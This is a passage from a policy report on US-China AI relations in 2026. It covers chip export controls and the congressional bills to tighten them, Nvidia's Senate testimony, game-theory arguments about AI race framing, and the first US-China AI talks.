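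Agreement on denying chips to China grew stronger in the autumn, after reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang had been the target of a suspected Chinese intelligence operation. Moolenaar called on Congress to pass bipartisan export-control legislation (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar Joined Face the Nation to Discuss Nvidia and Jensen Huang*, 2026), and many Republicans signalled support for tighter rules (Talking Points Memo, *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls*). Members of both parties were again willing to restrict chip sales to China against the wishes of Nvidia, the most valuable American chip company.

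No comparable coalition supports diplomacy. No Republican signed either of the two largest requests for AI talks. Daines, Banks and Fitzpatrick, all Republicans, each accept some form of dialogue with Beijing, though Fitzpatrick's appeal did not call for a binding agreement or a pause. Dialogue needs no vote in Congress, but a treaty would need the support of 67 senators, and the 17 who asked for a formal agreement in September were all Democrats.

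## What do the fights over chip exports show about the consensus?

Members of both parties agree that China should not have America's best AI chips, and by early December 2026 they were close to writing that into law. The Trump administration and Nvidia have been the main opponents for two years, though both also want America to win the AI race. The outcome matters for diplomacy because advanced chips are among the few things that Chinese companies badly want and the US government can withhold.

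### How the controls work

The Commerce Department decides which AI chips to restrict mainly by a score called total processing performance. The score is roughly how many trillion operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. According to the anonymous Compute Law Blog, the controls begin at a score of 4,800. Since October 2023 the department has also considered performance density, the score relative to the chip's size, which lets it restrict some less powerful chips.

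Officials then check whether the buyer is on the department's Entity List, which names foreign companies whose activities it considers contrary to US security. Suppliers need a licence to sell these companies many kinds of goods. Licence applications reviewed under a "presumption of denial" almost always fail, while an exporter that meets certain conditions has a real chance under case-by-case review. Much of the fight over Nvidia's chips has been about which of these two policies should apply to which chip.

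China could also make its own chips, so Washington restricts exports of the machines used to make them. The most important are lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon with ultraviolet light. The Dutch company ASML is a leading supplier, and the Biden administration negotiated with the Netherlands and Japan to bring their controls into line with America's. Washington also claims authority over foreign goods made with American technology. Since 2020, US rules have covered any factory in the world that uses American equipment or software to make chips for Huawei, which designs China's Ascend AI chips. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) also shows that American companies still legally sold China $4.2 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2024, down from $5.1 billion in 2022.

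Nvidia found the first way around the chip rules, and it was lawful. After the Commerce Department restricted the A100 and H100 chips in October 2022, Nvidia made versions for China with a slower connection between chips, cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. DeepSeek used one of these, the H800. Its success, often cited as proof that the controls failed, partly reflects a gap that the department closed in October 2023. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has less computing power but fast memory, and is well suited to running already trained models.

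Other methods are harder to stop. Huawei used design firms as go-betweens to get Ascend chips made in Taiwan. Smugglers send restricted chips to China through third countries. A Chinese company can also rent time on chips in a foreign data centre, so no chip has to enter China. Biden's AI Diffusion Rule would have limited such remote access, but the Trump administration repealed it. According to *BIS Export Policy Shift*, by the data centre builder Introl, the House has since voted 369 to 22 for a Remote Access Security Act to close the gap.

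### Trump's decisions on the H20, the H200 and Blackwell

The Biden administration mostly tightened the rules. It restricted more chips and chipmaking machines in 2023, and in December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on. The second Trump administration has both tightened and loosened them. In April 2025 it told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. By July it had relented, and in August it approved sales of the H20 and a comparable chip from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, in return for 15 per cent of the proceeds.

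In the same months it used another control as a bargaining tool. In May 2025 the department told makers of chip-design software that they needed licences to sell to China. It dropped the requirement in July, after Beijing agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets to American firms. Some former US officials objected to both deals, saying that Washington had previously refused to let China negotiate over national security controls.

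The larger change came in December 2025, when Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip, if the US government received 25 per cent of the sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. Chips now qualify for case-by-case review if their performance score is below 21,000 and they transfer less than 6,500 gigabytes per second to and from memory. The new score limit is more than four times the 4,800 at which the controls begin.

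Exporters must certify that sales to China will not delay any American order or take up factory capacity that American buyers need. Shipments of a given chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples before export. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. A Chinese company can apply to use H200s in China, but the presumption of denial still applies if it wants them for a data centre outside China, such as one in Malaysia.

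The government collects its 25 per cent as a tariff when the chips arrive from Taiwan for testing. This may be illegal, because Congress has forbidden fees charged "in connection with" export licences and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. In *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), the Congressional Research Service found arguments on both sides and doubted that a court would decide soon, because the chipmakers have little reason to sue. If they won, the government could refuse the licences.

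Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of the controls, said in a Bureau of Industry and Security statement that selling the H200 under these conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". This is the Action Plan's idea of victory, in which America wins by having the most customers. But Chinese customers bought few of the chips. Within days of Trump's December announcement, David Sacks said that China was "rejecting" the H200, according to Roy's *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (2026). In late February a Commerce official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s there, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). The government granted licences in May, but Nvidia said they had attracted little interest, and H200 sales to China made up less than 1 per cent of its data centre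 revenue in the second quarter, Roll Call reported.

American refusals don't seem to explain this. According to Nash (2026), in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties*, documents that surfaced in November indicate that the administration had approved very large sales to Chinese companies. By December Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under licence, though it still earned $2.4 billion in a quarter from less advanced chips in China. The department still reviews H200 applications case by case and bars sales of Blackwell, the more powerful generation that followed.

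### What Congress wants instead

The dispute in Congress has centred on five bills. Supporters have tried to attach most of them to the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

| Bill | What it would do | Main sponsors | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Give American buyers first refusal on advanced chips | Banks (R) | Dropped from the previous defence bill |
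| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or stock checks for exported chips, and reports of diversion | Cotton (R), with support from both parties | House committee 42–0; cleared for the defence bill |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; give Congress 30 days to block other licences | Banks (R), Warren (D) | House committee 42–2; cleared for the defence bill |
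| MATCH Act | Press allies to restrict chipmaking machines, and impose US controls if they don't | Ricketts and Risch (R), Schumer and Kim (D) | Cleared for the defence bill |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Create a programme for whistleblowers on export violations | Rounds (R), Warner (D) | Not among the three bills cleared |

The GAIN AI Act, which would put American buyers first, is the clearest case of Congress opposing the White House and Nvidia. Nvidia lobbied in 2025 to have the measure removed from the defence bill, and the White House backed the company, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. A few weeks later the administration put a similar condition into its own H200 rule, under which exports may not delay American orders. The administration seems to have objected less to putting American buyers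 first than to Congress setting the terms.

After that defeat, the hawks tried again with broader bills. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, six days after the department announced the H200 rule, according to Introl's *The H200 Paradox*. That version would have banned Blackwell sales for two years. Banks got the bill into the Senate's defence bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). In September most of the industry was still lobbying against the chip bills, though Anthropic reportedly was not. The Dutch government had objected to the MATCH Act on ASML's behalf.

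Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last person whose approval the sponsors needed. On 3 December he supported the bills publicly for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). As concessions, the sponsors had limited the Blackwell ban to 18 months and replaced an outright ban on ASML servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement to get American permission. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, and Trump had to sign it.

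Congress has been less united against the White House than these lopsided votes may suggest. At a House hearing in January, several Republicans supported the plan to review H200 sales if officials vetted the buyers properly. Bill Huizenga of Michigan said he appreciated the rule but warned that rules are only as good as "your willingness to enforce them", according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule* (2026). Brian Mast of Florida, the Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican chairman, was deeply concerned about China's access to the chips but repeatedly answered Democrats' criticisms by pointing to the rule's safeguards. Nearly everyone votes for chip controls when given the chance, but Republican leaders were slower to hold a vote that might embarrass the president.

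The administration does not fully side with Nvidia, either. By late November the Commerce Department had restricted seven Asian companies, and federal investigators were examining whether traders had illegally rerouted chips. Democrats still think the administration has done too little. In July, Warren invoked a statutory power to demand its enforcement records, according to *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026), a statement from the Senate Banking Committee's Democrats.

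### Jensen Huang before the Senate

On 3 December, the day Scott endorsed the bills, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to Scott's committee. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang told the senators he believed, "regretfully", that smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips. It was the first time he had acknowledged that smugglers had taken Nvidia's advanced chips to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

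Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips, and Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials reportedly suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he said that he had never given her confidential information and that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer "it believed" would divert them to China. The words "it believed" matter because the law limits an exporter's liability based on what it knew about where its goods would end up. Nvidia could therefore have complied with the rules, as Huang maintains, even if large numbers of its chips reached China.

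Huang called smuggling too complex for any one company to stop. Nvidia has developed software, Fleet Intelligence, that can track its processors, and in the week of the hearing the company said it would require foreign companies that rent out AI computing to use it. This is a step towards what the Chip Security Act would make compulsory.

Huang and the senators drew opposite conclusions from the race with China. Huang wrote that "America must win the global AI competition," and his first principle was that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology. Scott wanted the door to China "slammed shut". Warren, who backs all three of the bills cleared for the defence package, said "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". Huang's second principle was that Americans should get the most advanced chips first, much as the GAIN AI Act would have required. Banks reminded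 him that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against that bill and asked if he was now saying he supported it.

Trump continued to support Huang. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Trump had called Huang twice during Huang's brief absence as chief executive that autumn, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about Huang's return. The Republican-controlled committee authorised a subpoena for Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, in case he did not appear voluntarily on 17 December. Republicans who had avoided criticising Trump's chip deals a year earlier were now prepared to compel a cabinet member to explain them.

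### From chips to models

Washington has also begun trying to keep AI models from China. Biden's Diffusion Rule, an early attempt, would have restricted exports of the *weights* of the most advanced closed American models, those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone would need them to run a copy. Trump's officials repealed the whole rule, including the restriction on weights.

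Distillation, which OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of using, is harder to prevent than theft of the weights, because it requires only an American model's answers to the developer's questions. In April 2026 a White House memo extended the government's policy from chips to distillation. Customs officers cannot stop distillation, because the developer gets the answers through an ordinary account. American AI companies have to distinguish customers who are copying a model from those who are merely using it a lot, and a ban on Chinese users would not stop someone who signs up through an intermediary.

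In June 2026 the administration went further and used export controls against an American developer's products, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Senators later complained about the effect on foreign customers. If the United States promised another country to keep certain models off the market, it would need a legal way to make its own companies comply, and in this case the government used export controls to do that without asking Congress for a new law. Foreign governments might take this as evidence that Washington could keep such a promise, but they might also conclude that it will cut off their access whenever it likes.

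### Do the controls stand in the way of an agreement?

Critics argue that the export controls make Beijing distrust anything Washington proposes about AI. American officials have given Beijing reasons for distrust. Sullivan called for the largest possible lead, and people worried about AI risk played a part in the 2022 controls. A Chinese official who knows this history might well suspect that a proposal to limit large training runs for safety is another attempt to hold China back.

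Chip tracking could raise the same suspicion. In July 2025, weeks after Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 again, China's internet regulator summoned the company over the chip's security. The Chip Security Act would make tracking a condition of export. An American arms control expert could see tracking as a way to verify an agreement, but the Chinese regulator would see it as a foreign government monitoring equipment in China's data centres.

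Beijing's public objections have been mainly about trade. In July 2026, when senators moved to put three of the bills into the defence package, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). A Chinese government statement quoted by Roll Call said such measures "would severely undermine the international economic and trade order". Two months later Xi agreed to the Super Intelligence Dialogue, although Washington still barred Blackwell sales and the bills were pending. So access to the best American chips can't have been a strict condition for talking about AI.

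Easing the chip controls might still become a condition for an agreement. China gives up little by joining a dialogue. It would give up much more under an agreement to stop or slow development that left American companies with far more computing power than Chinese ones, and Beijing could reasonably ask for more chips, or for limits that fell more heavily on the side that was ahead. China has already raised chips in other negotiations. In 2025 it reportedly wanted Washington to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory as part of a trade deal.

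Critics also say that controls push China to build its own chips, which would leave Washington with less influence later. This argument has some merit, but China's drive for self-sufficiency is older than the controls. Its government set out in 2014 to build a world-leading chip industry by 2030. China continued its efforts when Trump relaxed the rules, urging companies to avoid the H20 and effectively blacklisting another chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The Congressional Research Service suggested in 2025 that Beijing might be complaining about weaker chips in order to get better ones. That explanation looks less convincing now that China has also shown little interest in the much stronger H200.

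The critics can reasonably reply that the controls added to China's determination to make its own chips, and that lifting them won't quickly undo that. By 2025 Chinese officials had watched Washington ban one chip after another, then ban and permit the H20 within about three months. A government that expects another ban will want its own supply even while it can buy from abroad. Chinese companies still seem to want American chips, though, judging by the smuggling trade.

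Supporters of controls think that scarcity gives the United States leverage. The 2025 exchange of design software for magnets shows that Beijing will give something up to have a control lifted. But China had leverage too, since it had been withholding the magnets, and Washington got minerals in return. In the H20 and H200 deals, Washington asked for money. These bargains show that controls can be traded, but none required either country to be more careful with AI, so they don't show that controls can be traded for safety measures.

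Another argument for controls is that an agreement would be easier to verify if most advanced chips stayed in places where governments could count them. The H200 rule already requires exporters to report how many chips they ship and who will use them remotely, and the Chip Security Act would add location checks. Inspectors could build on these records, but the records would leave out smuggled chips and those that Huawei makes. The more of its own chips China produces, the less inspectors could learn about its computing power from American export records. Verification would then depend on China agreeing to inspections, and denying it chips does nothing to bring that about.

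The bills now in the defence package would limit what an American president could offer China. Under the AI OVERWATCH Act, the president could not promise China Blackwell chips for at least 18 months, and Congress would have 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. Brian Mast's House version of the act, H.R. 6875, would generally forbid certain chip sales to China unless Congress passed a law approving them, according to the Congressional Research Service. Chinese negotiators could be surer that the controls would last, which might make any eventual concession more valuable. But any agreement that gave China more chips in return for restraint would have to get past members of Congress who have spent two years trying to stop Trump from allowing such sales.

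## How could talk of a race make an AI agreement harder to reach?

Chip controls limit what American negotiators can offer China. Critics of the race frame argue more broadly that describing AI as a race spoils the chances of an agreement even when both countries would gain from one. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) separated the dangers of talking about a race from the dangers of running one. A real race might tempt developers to cut corners on safety, or make war more likely, but talk of a race might do damage before any race begins. CNAS, a Washington defence think tank, similarly warned in *Killer Apps* (2019) that the arms race narrative reflects a mistaken view of AI's risks and "introduces significant new risks".

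Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, has since developed this into the argument that the race for decisive strategic advantage is a "dangerous fiction". In a 2026 chapter quoted by Rendall and colleagues, he concludes that the story of China racing America to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He warns that the story could become self-fulfilling, because Chinese leaders who hear often enough that America is racing for dominance may decide that they have to race too.

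Rendall and colleagues share this worry, but the critics are a small and overlapping group, so their agreement adds less support than the same number of independent publications would. Ó hÉigeartaigh also worked on the study behind Transformer's history of the frame. Rendall's two co-authors, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, had already written in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that they didn't think a race to AGI was under way.

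The argument depends on several steps. Talk of a race has to make leaders think worse of the rival, make cooperation politically harder at home, crowd out other policies and weaken the people in China who argue for guardrails. Each side's spending then has to confirm the other's fears, which starts the process again.

### From words to policy

Some influential Americans are too pessimistic about China. At a House hearing in June 2025, Thomas Mahnken wrongly suspected that nobody in China was having a conversation about AI risk like the one in the room. Four months earlier, leading Chinese scientists and policy specialists had openly launched a counterpart to the West's AI safety institutes on the sidelines of a summit in Paris. They had their government's support, as Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke recount in The Wire China.

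That doesn't show that race talk caused the mistake. A person who already distrusts Beijing will find the race frame convincing, so the belief may come before the talk. China's government also gives outsiders reasons to distrust it that are unrelated to American talk of a race.

There is more direct evidence that pursuing cooperation is politically risky. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argues that the race narrative makes it hard for politicians to pursue cooperation "without appearing to concede advantage". At a 2026 Capitol Hill panel with two Chinese scientists, Senator Bernie Sanders called for more international cooperation on AI regulation. Transformer reports that conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials". The head of the American Edge Project, an advocacy group with funding from Meta, said that lawmakers like Sanders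 were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the "real threat to AI safety" was letting any other nation set the global standard.

But around the same time, the Wall Street Journal reported that Washington and Beijing were considering official talks on AI, led by Bessent. By September, 46 Democrats in Congress had publicly asked for some kind of talks. Looking soft evidently hurts some politicians more than others, and the risk doesn't deter all of them from raising the subject.

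It is harder to test whether the frame crowds out other policies, because nobody can observe the bills that Congress would have passed without it. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer of an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." If so, proposals unrelated to beating China must get less attention. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, also thinks the frame "crowds out room for more meaningful policy and engagement". These are only opinions, though informed ones. At least one case points the other way. The House China committee used rivalry with Beijing to argue for a bigger AI Safety Institute.

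Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, describes a more specific kind of crowding out in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. He criticizes what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country becomes safer by dismantling safety oversight in order to dominate AI. He sets aside whether the race is real. He thinks deregulation would not bring the lasting lead, faster innovation or better national security that its supporters promise, because rivals catch up within months, unclear liability deters companies more than clear rules do, and a country that drops safeguards such as screening DNA orders makes an attack on itself easier. When every government cites its rivals as the reason to drop safeguards, all of them become more exposed.

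Abiri also argues that this competitive logic reduces international coordination to "toothless declarations of principle". This is plausible, because an AI safety agreement would require the United States to regulate its own companies. A government that has told voters such rules will lose the race would struggle to offer them to China in exchange for similar commitments. The suggestion in Abiri's title that deregulation is mutual is less convincing, because neither country has simply deregulated. China's ruling party resolved in 2024 to set up oversight systems for AI safety, and the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws.

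The best-known evidence of the effect inside China is a single remark. Sacks was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference in July 2025, just as the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan. At one meeting there, a Chinese participant pointed to the plan's opening sentence, about a race for global dominance, and said it made things very hard for people in China who were trying to argue for safety guardrails. This is plausible, because an official who proposes caution while the US declares a race may have his loyalty questioned. But Transformer doesn't name the speaker, and we can't tell from the remark whether anyone lost an argument because of the plan.

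China's public position did not harden in response. At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang announced an AI governance plan that called for global solidarity. A year later, Xi Jinping told the 2026 conference that "human wisdom and international consensus" should guide AI's development, according to *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. Such statements are easy for a government to make and make China look responsible, so they are better evidence of its diplomacy than of who is winning inside the Chinese system.

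A better sign of damage came in September 2026, when American AI executives called for slowing frontier development. Beijing dismissed some of the warnings as "fearmongering" and saw the calls as an attempt to hold China back, according to Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* If Chinese officials see a safety proposal as a tactic in the race, its supporters in Beijing will find it harder to defend. Beijing also has a more immediate fear, that people will use AI to tear society apart, according to Thorbecke's earlier column in The Straits Times, *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026).

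Finally, each side has to see the other's spending as a threat. Xiao writes that mistrust leads policymakers to interpret "even defensive or precautionary measures as offensive or strategic moves". AI spending is easy to misread this way because the same data centre can serve a hospital or an army. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which harsher American technology controls push a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. Liu (2026) argues in *Xi Jinping has made China's hard-tech rise core to his policy* that American containment is fuelling China's technology drive.

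Both accounts concern Washington's actions, and neither separates those from its rhetoric. The critics' case would be stronger if they could point to a Chinese spending decision that officials justified by citing American rhetoric.

### A worked example

A simple game shows how beliefs alone could lead two states to race to build dangerous AI when both might otherwise hold back. Each state chooses whether to race or hold back without knowing what the other will do. The numbers give the value of each outcome to the state choosing, on an arbitrary scale, and its rival faces the same choice.

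| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

Both states prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome, but a state that holds back alone gets nothing. Suppose a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is better only if *p* is above 2/3. At *p* = 0.75, holding back is worth 3 and racing is worth 2.75. At *p* = 0.5, holding back is worth 2 and racing is worth 2.5.

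Suppose both states start out thinking there is a 0.75 chance that the other will hold back, and a year of hostile speeches lowers each one's estimate to 0.5. Both now race and get a payoff of 2 instead of 4, although neither has changed what it wants. Each also sees the other racing, which seems to confirm its suspicions.

The political penalty for looking soft also makes restraint less likely. If a leader who holds back loses half a point at home whatever the rival does, *p* has to exceed 5/6 before holding back is the better choice. If the leader loses a full point, holding back is never the better choice.

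Belief in a decisive strategic advantage does more damage, because it raises the payoff that leaders expect from racing alone. Suppose they come to think that racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, racing is now worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than the 4*p* from restraint at every possible value of *p*. Even a state that is certain of its rival's restraint does better by racing, so reassurance can't solve the problem, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

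Verification can make restraint the better choice much more easily in the first game than in the second. Suppose inspections give a state early warning that its rival is cheating, so that holding back alone is worth 1.5 instead of 0. With the prize at 3, the threshold falls from 2/3 to 1/3, and two quite suspicious states could both hold back. With the prize at 5, racing is still the better choice at every *p*. Inspectors would have to catch cheating early enough to bring the prize below 4, the value of mutual restraint. If a state caught in time ends up in an ordinary race worth 2, for instance, and inspectors catch half of all cheating in time, then cheating against a rival that holds back is worth 3.5 on average. Holding back is then the better choice when *p* is above 1/2.

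The numbers are invented, and the example is simplified. Real governments deal with each other for years and can punish cheating later, which usually makes cooperation easier. They can also slow down a little instead of choosing between restraint and a sprint. The United States is ahead, so the two countries would lose different amounts by holding back. American companies are also racing one another, and a president would have to restrain them before promising anything to Beijing. Most importantly, the example shows what would follow if speeches and slogans changed beliefs about the rival or the prize, but it assumes that change rather than providing evidence for it.

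### Is China racing to superintelligence?

If China is already racing to superintelligence, American politicians who say so are describing a danger rather than creating one. But China's official plans mostly support the critics of race talk. According to *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026), the five-year plan of March 2026 mentions AI 52 times, about five times as often as the previous plan, and gives computing power its own chapter. The accompanying goal is to integrate AI across 90 per cent of the economy by 2030, though a hawk could still cite the mentions and the chapter as signs of a sprint. VandeHei connects much of Beijing's thinking to weaknesses at home, including an ageing population and youth unemployment of 19 per cent.

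Transformer notes that China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. A country gains from such technologies more by using them widely than by inventing them. The Chinese term for AGI also translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which sounds more like a useful tool than the end of a race.

China's government has made no concerted move to bring the country's computing power under central control, which Transformer considers necessary for any serious state effort to build AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign of a Manhattan-style project in China, and reported that most influential policy advisers there doubted that AGI was imminent. Rendall and colleagues add that neither China nor the US has yet shown the secrecy of the nuclear arms race.

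Chinese companies give away some of their best models. In July 2026, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that anyone can download. A government that expected its leading models to give it mastery over its rivals would have an obvious reason to stop such releases. Open release makes more sense as a way to win users and influence standards. This is still competition with the United States, much like the Trump administration's effort to have the world run on American technology.

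Spending is a less reliable guide to intentions. Zhipu AI had raised about $2 billion in its funding rounds and stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. But VandeHei reports that by September 2026 most experts placed China's best models about half a year behind America's, on a fraction of the investment. Chinese companies may therefore not need to spend as much as American ones, whatever they are aiming for. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the Chinese companies' different course partly to Beijing's priorities and partly to constraints on the industry. If the constraints matter most, China's aims could change as soon as it has enough chips.

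The most recent statements sound the most like a race. In November 2026 Zhipu said it wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs (2026) collects these remarks in a LessWrong post, *Trump on superintelligence*, and has the impression that Chinese companies now take human-level AI seriously but not yet superintelligence. That distinction may not last long if models start training their successors.

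Chinese writers also use the language of competition. In an essay of September 2026, Zhou Li (*从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*) describes an escalating contest between models and a shrinking gap between China and the United States. Zhou's evidence includes Kimi K3's fourth place in an independent ranking of 189 models. The essay is about competition over rankings, prices and electricity, not about who reaches superintelligence first. Still, it makes Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim that race talk comes almost entirely from the American side harder to extend to AI competition in general.

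Chinese officials have started to take the danger more seriously. In mid-November, an article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that if AI went through an "intelligence explosion", its aims might diverge from what people expect and threaten humanity's survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thought this was the strongest warning of existential risk yet from a Chinese outlet of such standing. The article did not call for slowing down and may not reflect a change of policy, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that American talk of a race has silenced the people in China who worry about AI.

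The public record up to late 2026 shows Chinese companies moving towards the kind of AI that could lead to superintelligence, but it doesn't show a state-led race to build it. The companies may be responding to American talk of a race, which would make that talk a self-fulfilling prophecy. Or they may have watched AI improve and reached the same conclusions as their American competitors. Both explanations fit the evidence, so it doesn't establish that talk of a race caused the companies to move in this direction.

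### Interests, precedents and fear

Defenders of the frame can reasonably reply that rivalry comes from interests, not words. China and the United States disagree over Taiwan, both their armed forces want better AI, and their companies want the same customers, so they would compete whatever politicians called it. Ferguson wrote in June 2026 that the only constraints on the race between the superpowers were financial and physical, which would mean that how politicians describe the race has little effect on it.

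*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) offers some support. In its games, races emerged between companies, between companies backed by governments, and directly between states. The paper attributes these races to the enormous money, power and control that advanced AI might bring, which tempt every powerful player to see a race. However, players in a game have nothing real at stake, and they may have already had the idea of a race before they began playing.

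Critics can answer that a country's interests depend on what its leaders think they can win. Nobody has seen a country gain a decisive strategic advantage from AI, so leaders can only guess whether racing alone is worth 3 or 5, and they get their guesses from advisers, executives and think tanks. How people talk about AI may well matter more than how they talked about nuclear weapons, whose power everyone had seen by August 1945.

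The Cold War is some evidence against the critics, though. American and Soviet leaders spoke of each other at least as harshly as American and Chinese leaders do now, and they still set up hotlines and signed arms control agreements. The United States also shared information with Moscow about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Rendall and colleagues cite this as a model for AI, since no country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. But the more ambitious plans to put atomic energy under international control failed.

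The United States and China have also reached understandings on AI while competing over it. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which acknowledged the risk of catastrophic harm from AI. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping later agreed that AI should not control decisions about nuclear weapons. Biden's officials were tightening chip controls throughout this period, so framing AI as a race doesn't rule out every agreement, though neither of these required either country to slow down or let in inspectors.

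The US and China share some concerns about AI that an agreement could build on. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 44 policy and company documents from the two countries, in the original languages. They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk they tracked except privacy. But they collected the documents in April 2024, before Trump returned to office, and his officials have since avoided the word "safety". The strong overlaps were also on matters such as telling users how a system works, which are easier to agree on than limits to frontier AI.

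Fear of a race could push leaders towards a deal. The worked example assumed that a two-sided race is bad but survivable. If leaders instead expect it to end in a loss of control, they might value it at −1, which is worse than holding back alone. With the prize still at 3, racing is then worth 4*p* − 1, one point less than holding back, however little the two sides trust each other. If so, the people who warn most loudly about a race may be helping to prevent it. The *Qiushi* article suggests that this fear is spreading in Beijing, and Trump said on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails".

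This works only if leaders fear the race more than they want to win it. With the prize for winning set at 5, each state would hold back only if it thought its rival more likely than not to race, and either might race in the hope that the other would back down. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote. Schmidt and Wang, who had both spent years telling Washington that it must not fall behind, warn with Hendrycks that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than let that happen.

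The frame's effect probably depends on what an agreement requires. Xiao, who dislikes the race narrative, doesn't expect a grand bargain and suggests starting with technical exchanges on safety testing, joint exercises and a way to communicate about AI accidents. A country that took part in these would give up none of its lead and would have little to gain by cheating. In September, 17 senators asked Trump to consider a mutual pause. A pause would require each side to stop trying to get ahead, which is the goal that people who see AI as a race value most.

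## Did hawks in Congress stop the 2026 AI talks with Beijing, and could they stop an agreement?

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and their governments set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Hawks in Congress complained about the summits but stopped none of this. The talks did not produce a pause in AI development. Hawks would have much more power over an agreement that limited what American companies may build.

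### Geneva and Lima

Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, and officials from the White House and the State Department met a Chinese delegation in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans had told reporters beforehand that export controls were not open to negotiation. At the meeting they raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions. Each side published its own account instead of a joint statement. The two governments held no second round before Biden left office.

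Biden and Xi themselves got further in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment didn't need a vote in Congress. It is narrow, and neither country can check whether the other is keeping it. But both governments included it in their accounts of the meeting, so neither can easily deny having made it.

### From Beijing to New York

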